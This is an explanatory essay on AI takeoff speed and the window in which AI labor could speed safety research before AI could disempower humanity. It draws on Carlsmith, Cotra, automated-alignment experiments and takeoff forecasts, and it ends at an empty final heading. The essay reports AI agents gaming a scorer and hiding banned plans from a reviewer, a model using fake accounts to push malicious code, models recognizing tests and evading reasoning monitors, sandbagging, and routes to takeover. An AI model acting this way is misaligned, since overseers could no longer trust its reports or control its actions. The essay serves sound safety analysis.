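# Takeoff Speed and the Window for Using AI Labor on Safety

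## What is the window, and what opens and closes it?

Many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on help from AI itself. They assume there will be a window in which AI systems can greatly speed up safety research, or help companies and governments hold back on AI development, but cannot yet take control away from people. The length of this window depends on how fast AI improves and how much more capable it must be to take control than to provide substantial help.

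The window could be short because AI has begun to do AI research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system creating a better AI system, which then creates a better one, and so on. He writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that AI's current skill in programming, mathematics and long stretches of coherent work makes it seem plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and expect them to automate most AI research and development within a few years if current trends hold. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that this automation compresses years of advances into months or less. The co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's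 chief scientist, consider such an explosion far from certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists factors they say could slow it, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, OpenAI says its AI agents already do three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

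*Takeoff* is the rise from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Much of the worry about a fast takeoff concerns the *software-only feedback loop*, in which AI improves the algorithms and data used to build AI, producing AI that is better at AI research without any additional chips. The runaway form of this loop is often called a *software intelligence explosion*.

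*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines *misalignment* as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. A misaligned system might also *scheme*, meaning that it deliberately hides aims that conflict with its developers' aims. A scheming system could hand in safety research that looks sound but isn't.

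AI labor could contribute to safety research by designing and running alignment experiments and searching the inside of a neural network for signs of deception. It could also help people coordinate and hold back, for instance by negotiating agreements or designing ways to verify that a rival has stopped a training run.

### How the idea developed

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* (2022), the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed determines what safety researchers should see as their job. If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people already worried about it will do most of the alignment research that ever happens. If takeoff is slow, AI becomes a very big deal before it reaches general human ability, and many alignment problems show up early in systems that don't threaten anyone's survival. Industry then works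 on those problems for its own reasons, and the worried minority should look for the parts that industry will neglect. Shlegeris had also changed his mind about several proposed techniques that use AI to check AI. He now thought developers would try the simple versions on their own, because by then they would be used to asking their systems questions and would naturally ask them about the next system.

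That post did not address how long such AI would stay both useful and safe to employ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith does so in *AI for AI safety* (2025), where he calls this period the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and places it in a model. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic, as he discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), and speaks only for himself.

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, called much the same period "crunch time" in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy...*. Crunch time begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company. Progress that would otherwise take ten to thirty years might then take between six months and two years. The systems at the start of this period might not be very dangerous,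 but more dangerous ones would soon follow. Cotra wants society to use that moment to redirect as much AI labor as it can from building better AI to protecting against it, through alignment research, repair of software vulnerabilities, defenses against engineered disease, and better collective decisions. She observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this in their published safety plans.

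### Carlsmith's model

The model, which Carlsmith first laid out in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), starts with one developer and one scale of capability. The *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI that the developer has built or deployed. The *safety range* extends up to the most powerful AI that the developer could build and deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

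Carlsmith names three "security factors" that affect the window. Safety progress pushes the range upward. Risk evaluation shows the developer where the frontier is and where the range ends. Capability restraint stops the frontier from advancing when the next step would leave the range. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave partly covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight that reveals some of it, but they also need the patience to stand still while the lamp melts the slime.

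AI labor affects the window through two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI does more of the research that produces better AI, so the frontier advances faster. In the safety loop, AI that developers can already use safely strengthens the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI for better safety work. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If capability research speeds up many times over while alignment research is still limited by slow and scarce human labor, the frontier soon leaves the range unless somebody holds it back for a long time. But Carlsmith notes in a footnote that while the frontier stands still, the safety loop stalls too, because it gets no more capable AI to work with.

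The sweet spot is a band on the capability scale. At its lower edge AI becomes able to improve the security factors radically, provided that people manage to draw the ability out in usable form (the field's word is *elicit*). At its upper edge AI gains an option for disempowering humanity that has a non-trivial chance of success. In the terms that the rest of the subject needs:

- The *opening threshold* is the capability level at which AI systems greatly speed up safety research or coordination, if people can draw out their abilities.
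- The *closing threshold* is the capability level at which AI systems could disempower humanity despite the countermeasures in place, so that employing them requires trusting their motives.
- The *window* is the period between the two.

Carlsmith calls the zone above the closing threshold the "spicy zone". AI in this zone could take over, and people depend on it choosing not to. Their exposure is greater when there are more routes to takeover, when each route is easier, and when takeover would require only a few AI systems rather than the cooperation of very many.

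AI labor can still be useful after the window closes. If alignment research has gone well enough, the safety range extends past the closing threshold, and developers can keep using systems whose motives they have reason to trust. But they can no longer safely use very capable AI without that trust.

This is why arguments about the window tend to turn into arguments about delay and handoff. *Delay* means slowing or stopping the growth of capability to gain time, possibly with help from AI. Carlsmith suggests that if only a limited amount of delay is possible, it might be most useful inside the sweet spot. *Handoff* means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors and managing the risks, including making strategic decisions. Alignment research can be automated without a full handoff. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith describes a more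 modest milestone, the "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product", a phrase he takes from the researcher Jan Leike), which is AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People might still supervise such a system, reading its work as it comes out and stepping in when something looks wrong.

### Both thresholds move

AI is unlikely to become useful for every kind of safety work at once. Carlsmith notes that help with coordination might take less capability than help with alignment research. He sorts research by how well people can check it. Raising a measurable score is the easiest to check. Ordinary experimental science is harder, though people have a good record at it. The hardest is conceptual work, where the only test is to think hard about whether an argument holds, and some alignment research is conceptual.

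*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives rough numbers for such differences. Its author scored ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as feedback quality and task length, combined those scores with ratings from three AI models, and took a weighted sum. For ease of automation, the five capability areas average 6.45 and the five safety areas 5.21, but scores differ more within each group than between the two averages. Among the safety areas, alignment theory gets 4.04 and tests for dangerous capabilities get 5.93. Among the capability areas, better pre-training algorithms get 5.37 and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act on its own, gets 7.35. These are one person's estimates after about a week of thought, and the author warns that they are sensitive to the weights.

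A commenter disputed the part about task length. At some stage AI will do well on tasks that take hours but fail on tasks that take months. The commenter expects this to hamper capability research more, because progress there requires measuring how well the AI performs on long tasks, while many areas of alignment research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help both kinds of research about equally in the near term, since both involve implementing experiments and building datasets. They find it hard to predict which it will help more after that. So it is plausible that the window for safety work opens late, but going by these views, that claim rests on judgment.

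The closing threshold depends on the world as well as on the AI. Carlsmith lists countermeasures that would raise it, including software with formal proofs of security, monitoring for AI that operates outside anyone's control, tools that detect manipulation, and cheap diagnostics and vaccines against engineered disease. AI could do much of this work during the window, which would lengthen it. Some of the work is slow however capable the AI is, so Cotra would start stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines early. Carlsmith's scale counts the access that people give AI along with its skill, so a company can also move closer to the threshold without training anything new, by connecting its systems to more of its own infrastructure.

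A small calculation shows how much depends on these shifts. Suppose that an index of capability stands at 1 when takeoff begins and doubles every three months. It reaches 2 at month 3, 16 at month 12 and 32 at month 15. If O is the opening threshold, C the closing threshold and T the doubling time, then

window = T × log₂(C / O)

With the same takeoff throughout, different thresholds give very different windows:

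| Opening threshold | Closing threshold | When capability reaches them | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | months 3 and 15 | 12 months |
| 16 | 32 | months 12 and 15 | 3 months |
| 16 | 16 | month 12 for both | none |
| 32 | 16 | months 15 and 12 | none, and the danger arrives 3 months before the help |

The window shrinks from twelve months to three if useful safety work needs eight times the assumed capability, perhaps because nobody can get trustworthy conceptual research out of weaker systems. If poor cyberdefenses also halve the capability at which the window closes, the remaining three months disappear. Countermeasures that double this closing threshold add three months whatever its initial value, but they add less if the doubling time shrinks as AI improves AI. None of these values is an estimate, and nobody could estimate them without an agreed unit of capability, which doesn't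 exist.

### How a window can fail

In the worst case, no window exists, because AI able to help radically is already able to take over. Carlsmith counters that AI able to seize control could probably also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, and that it would eventually have to solve alignment for itself when it built successors. So for at least some time before humans lose control, somebody probably has AI capable enough to help. The argument is decent for broadly capable systems, but it does not show that the gap is wide, and it hardly applies to narrow ones. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, raised the possibility that a model that excels at designing pathogens could arrive before any model that understands medicine and society well enough to devise the defenses. Carlsmith grants that the thresholds could come in the wrong order.

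The leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, goes further. According to Carlsmith, its position in early 2024 was that humanity should enhance human cognition first and leave technical alignment entirely to the enhanced humans, which would probably require a long global pause. On such views, AI labor stays unhelpful or unsafe until alignment has made radical progress, so a window for using it on safety would not help.

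A real gap between the thresholds is also of little use if AI crosses it in weeks. Shah and colleagues build their approach on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities do not jump far when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They set no limit on how fast capabilities can grow in calendar time. Under this assumption, developers would have intermediate systems to learn from, but might not have months to do so. An *overhang*, a stock of unused chips, known methods or unelicited abilities that permits a sudden jump, could let AI cross the gap even faster.

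Even a long window helps only if people can get safety work out of the AI. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to train on and few experts to grade the results. Graders who cannot tell good work from bad may reward work that merely persuades them. A scheming AI could also sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas (*sandbagging*). Countermeasures that stop a misaligned system from doing severe harm do not make it do its best. Shah and colleagues point out that only an aligned model will really try to align the next one. Carlsmith finds the prospect of using schemers frightening, but he is more hopeful about getting experimental work from them than conceptual work, because people can check experiments better.

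Cotra also worries about an "unlucky ordering" of abilities, in which AI becomes superb at AI research but remains poor at everything else. Its developers could then know for six months that crunch time had come and have no AI suited to any protective task, until the narrow systems find a design that quickly becomes a general superintelligence. She sees two reasons for hope. Much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so skill at one should carry over to the other. AI that is good at AI research could also work on its own gaps, for example by training versions that are better at biodefense or moral philosophy. She is less confident about negotiation, policy design and other work far from programming.

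She guesses that the most likely failure is that the companies will reach the window and not use it. They have made no quantitative promises about how much AI labor they will put into safety, and they will be under pressure from competitors. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety.

### What Cotra's plan requires

Cotra said the plan makes sense only if three conditions hold, and these rule out several of the failures above. There must be a period when AI transforms safety research but is not yet uncontrollably powerful or creating unacceptable risk. People must be able to notice that period as it approaches, and it must last at least six months to a year without any extraordinary slowdown. If AI instead passed some threshold of generality and became superintelligent within days or weeks, the plan would fail, probably before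 anyone noticed.

Noticing that the window has opened may be the hardest condition to meet. Benchmarks saturate, after which they can't measure how much further the systems have improved. A company well ahead of its rivals could keep its best AI for internal use, leaving outsiders to judge progress by weaker products. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, say every three months, and to report what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but it would appear late.

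Cotra offers the minimum of six months to a year as a judgment and does not derive it. It fits her and Wiblin's view that large companies rarely change direction abruptly. A company that had not planned ahead could spend a three-month window debating whether to redirect its AI. By default, Cotra expects about twelve months between automated AI research and vastly superhuman AI. She considers that far too little and would prefer ten years or more.

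### One window or many?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on *AI for AI safety*, thought its single scale of capability was an obvious oversimplification, but acceptable in a toy model. He was more troubled by the safety range, because the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from what it could deploy safely given its actual internal coordination. Each developer also has its own frontier and safety range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The frontier and the range influence each other too, so Wentworth saw no clear reason to treat them as separate. More broadly, he suspected that the essay classifies the worries people voice about AI, which may not match how things would really go wrong.

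Carlsmith conceded that his series risks relying too much on the existing debate, and asked where the model fails to match reality. He replied that his earlier essay includes many developers with different frontiers and ranges, and that he acknowledges in a footnote that capability has many dimensions and that a developer that can act safely may not. He had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. It seems natural to him that risk rises with frontier capability and that the ability to make AI safe has to keep up.

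That is a fair defense of the model as an aid to thinking, but it gives less support to using the model to put a single figure on the window's length. Capability has many dimensions, so there are many opening thresholds, and AI might be ready to help monitor other AI well before it can contribute to alignment theory. There are also many developers, and the first to pass the closing threshold ends the window for all of them. A cautious leader can add only its *lead time*, which is how long it can slow down before a less careful rival catches up. Suppose again that an index doubles every three months and the closing threshold is 32. A leader that never slows down gets there at month 15. If it stops at month 12 and a rival three months behind carries on, the rival gets there at month 18, so the leader's pause extends the window by three months.

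## Has the window already opened?

In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic published two studies of how well AI does safety research. In one, AI agents found better fixes for familiar alignment failures than experienced researchers proposed. In the other, the best model picked the stronger of two research proposals 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Much of the difference arises because the agents got a score after every attempt, while nobody can score a research proposal without relying on human judgment.

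### Fixing measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to train out of open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals) and claims that a source doesn't support.

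For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model and shared the result with all five agents. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from training the model to imitate a stronger one.

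The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so methods that help on only one benchmark score badly. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

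On all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on an extra benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool that stages adversarial conversations with a model.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on the same problem. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability.

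This comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct contest.

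Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. So on problems like these, the agents don't seem to need an experienced researcher to suggest a promising direction. An agent also costs only about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

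Chen and colleagues also tried a setup closer to what safety plans call for, in which a weaker system helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, and the audit does not cover other alignment problems.

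Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a banned plan from the automated reviewer (a few attempts involved more than one). None of the methods the paper reports came from these 39 attempts. But cheating was easier to catch here because the rules were explicit, the code was open to inspection, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

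Other work from 2026 fits the same pattern. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents outperformed human researchers at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. All three projects involve Anthropic, which sells the models that power the agents, so independent replication would be valuable.

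### Deciding what is worth doing

Researchers also need *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this skill by checking whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

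At first, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, about what chance would give. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of them.

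The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The ranking of models therefore means little, but the gap between models and people is larger than this margin of error.

Part of the gap may come from the design of the test. Some pairs contain two proposals written in answer to the same question, and Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well each proposal answers that question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It also did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Other weaknesses look more basic, such as sensitivity to order. Showing a model the same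 two proposals in the opposite order could shift its preference by up to 25 percentage points.

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. General progress may not be enough, though. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance on TASTE.

TASTE measures agreement with ten researchers, which is only an indirect measure of good judgment. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them. Most of the researchers could not agree with one another until they had talked. When Baig and colleagues examined the discussions, they found that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

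*IdeaTaste* (2026) makes that flattering explanation less likely, at least for AI research in general. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with research published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, placed the AI proposals furthest behind on expected success. The proposals with no human counterpart did worst, though they should have done well if the models were seeing opportunities that people had missed.

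### Why success on measurable problems does not carry over

Chen's agents could try about 150 methods because a bad method took up only half an hour and received a bad score. Much of alignment research has no such quick feedback. Baig and colleagues cite forecasting the risks from future AI systems, where nobody can check the answer in time. Another example is detecting deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends.

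*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AI systems doing it are not scheming. The agents might produce research, and an assessment of whether the next model is safe, that looks convincing but contains a critical error. If neither people nor other agents spot the error, developers would go ahead with unjustified confidence. Failing to find a solution would be much less dangerous, because everyone would know about it.

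More AI labor could make this worse. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts one flawed argument in twenty. A person who submits two flawed arguments will probably have both rejected, but an agent that submits 150 will get about seven or eight accepted. Chen's agents caused a small version of this problem when they resubmitted unchanged methods to get a lucky score. People could rerun that test, but for a conceptual argument they can only ask another reviewer, who may have the same blind spot.

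Even measurable failures will not always be as easy to test as the ten in the experiment. Chen and colleagues point out that new failures have no benchmark, and some may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test takes far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would narrow the window from both sides, since AI help with the hardest safety problems would come late while the systems kept advancing.

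One could reasonably reply that the boundary can move. Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a proper test, and agents could do much of that work. Agents could also run experiments on the methods people use to oversee AI, which might make conceptual work easier to judge later. This is a good reason to use agents now, though it doesn't show that they can already do the conceptual work.

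### Helping rivals agree

AI might also help by making it easier for companies or governments to hold back, but neither Chen's experiment nor TASTE bears on that. Some evidence comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which describes an AI trained to mediate by reading people's opinions, drafting a statement of common ground and revising it after their criticism. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those that human mediators wrote, and their views often moved closer together afterwards.

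That does help a group find wording its members can accept. But the participants were discussing social and political questions. Unlike rival AI developers, they did not have to give up a commercial or military advantage, or check afterwards that the others had kept a promise.

Checking may be the harder of the two. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training after a run of misalignment incidents, and that people in the field are discussing how outsiders could verify "pacing commitments". She worries that this gets ahead of the science. Companies don't make standardized risk claims that someone could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

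METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran into related difficulties when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A competitor reading the published version would therefore have to take much of it on trust. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

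If both sides trusted it, an AI inspector might help with the secrecy by reading a company's confidential records and releasing only a verdict. But it would be working from the same ambiguous evidence. So AI that can draft an acceptable compromise is still some way from being able to tell each company whether its rival has slowed down.

### How close is the closing threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings very low. In August it raised that estimate to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August estimate covers the models Anthropic had by July 15, including one it does not plan to release.

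In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument behind that estimate and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing.

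This is mildly reassuring about July but much less so about what comes next. If safety depended mostly on containment, somewhat more capable models might still be safe to employ, but if it depends mostly on the models' limited capability, each new model reduces the margin of safety.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends heavily on the company having noticed any severe misalignment in its models, and this is the weakest part of its argument. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but if one did, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models are better at acting covertly than it believes, that their abilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale, and that they recognize tests more often than it thinks.

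AI systems can already cause trouble outside a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This is far from disempowering humanity, but it does show a model pursuing a goal by deceiving people nobody had asked it to involve.

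Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognized that they were being tested. These explanations have very different implications for the closing threshold, and good behavior in the test does not distinguish between them.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released it in November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes its tests and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

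Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that models without the flaw always pass the safety tests. If the tests catch 90% of flawed models, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2%. If flawed models recognize many of the tests and behave well in them, so that the tests catch only 30%, a pass lowers the chance only to about 15%, and the developer can't tell from the pass which case applies.

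A model that recognizes a test of dangerous skills could also do badly on purpose, and its score would then be only a lower bound on its ability. METR agrees with Anthropic mostly because the models' capabilities are limited, so deliberate underperformance would weaken the strongest reason for thinking that the window is still open.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it, so GPT-6.2 Astra's awareness doesn't prove that it hides anything. Mowshowitz goes further than the evidence requires when he assumes that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. He has a stronger case that tests will probably become more misleading as models improve, so that an unchanged score may mean a worse situation. He also thinks that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still, for now, catch particular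 attempts at sabotage or escape. If that stops being true, developers may learn only from an incident that the window has closed.

### Open for some tasks

The window has already opened for safety work whose results can be scored reliably. The clearest case is finding training methods that reduce a known failure, and a company could assign many agents to that today. How much this speeds up safety research as a whole depends on how much of the research can be scored this way. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even instant results on the first half would only double the pace. So if the opening threshold is a great speedup of the entire field, it probably hasn't been reached yet.

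There is little sign that AI has reached the threshold for choosing research directions and judging conceptual arguments. Models can write thousands of proposals, but people still have to pick the good ones, which limits the pace. This could change without a new model, because people may not yet know how to draw out the judgment existing models have. For example, Fable 5 gained twelve points on TASTE just from thinking longer.

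AI is probably also good enough now to help with part of coordination, which is finding language that both sides of a negotiation can accept. There is no comparable evidence that it can make it possible to verify a rival's restraint, and without verification the agreed language may not be worth much.

The window had probably not closed by July 2026, at least for Anthropic's models. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rates the catastrophic risk from those models as low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Neither review covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which in November became the first OpenAI release to meet the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

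## How long do forecasters expect the window to last?

Forecasters almost always estimate the time between two AI milestones rather than the length of the window itself. The first milestone is usually the automation of coding or AI research, and the second is usually superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually every mental task. Several prominent estimates are about a year, though some of the same forecasters think three years or more is quite possible. But the window may open before AI automates all coding, since Chen's agents were already finding useful safety methods in August 2026. It probably also closes before superintelligence, because AI could disempower humanity without being superhuman at everything.

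### From a takeoff forecast to a window

If a forecast gives a gap of T months between two milestones, then

window = T + a − b

where a is how many months before the first milestone the window opens, and b is how many months before the last milestone it closes. If the window opens after the first milestone, a is negative.

In an invented forecast, AI automates all coding at month 0, matches the best human AI researchers at month 8, beats top experts at virtually every mental task at month 14 and becomes superintelligent at month 24. The headline figure would be a 24-month takeoff. If AI greatly speeds up safety research six months before it automates coding, and could disempower humanity once it beats top experts, the window runs from month −6 to month 14, or 20 months. If useful safety work needs the judgment of a top researcher, the window opens only at month 8. If skill at hacking and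 persuasion also makes AI dangerous by month 12, the window lasts only 4 months.

If every gap after month 0 were half as long, the 20-month window would shrink to 13 months and the 4-month window to 2. The longer window loses a smaller share because six of its months come before the takeoff begins, and a faster takeoff doesn't shorten those. So disagreement about what counts as useful safety work can matter as much as disagreement about takeoff speed.

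### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to quantify a takeoff. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. The model runs many simulations with different inputs, and each can pass through three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire programming staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters start from METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They extend the trend and guess what horizon an Automated Coder would require. They then move the date later if growth in chips or staff slows, and earlier if AI speeds up research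 in the meantime. They also allow horizons to grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers obsolete. This stage will be short if AI already has good research taste when it automates coding, or if its taste improves fast. Its length also depends on how much automated coding speeds up research. The speedup may be smaller than expected, because a company with unlimited programmers still needs chips to run experiments.

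In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that outperforms the best people by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks. This stage takes months in some simulations, but in others progress stalls and AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

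The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the group calls a *taste-only singularity*, in which each doubling of the research speedup takes less time than the one before, even though only the AI's research taste is improving. The definition assumes that AI has already fully automated AI research and gets no additional chips or better coding. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, but ideas become harder to find, so each gain takes more research than the last. The singularity happens only if the first effect outweighs the second.

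The group summarizes the race with a ratio, b, which is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one. It depends on how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 11 months when b is 0.7 and about 30 months when b is 1.2. At 0.7, even an endless series of doublings would fit into about 13 months, though in reality some limit would stop it.

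In the model's median case, the ratio b is 1.2, so improvements in taste alone don't produce a singularity. But doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the ratio is below 0.7, roughly the value behind *AI 2027*. The full model also includes growing computing power, which makes takeoff faster than these ratios alone suggest. The model focuses on taste, whereas Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on trends in software efficiency.

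In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, published estimates of the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that it would take less than one year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% after considering what the model leaves out.

Most of that adjustment moved probability from takeoffs of more than three years to takeoffs of one to three years. The model doesn't include the possibility that AI could help design and produce chips or automate other parts of the economy. A company with vast amounts of AI labor might also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland still left a 40% chance that takeoff would last at least three years.

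### What the 2026 updates changed

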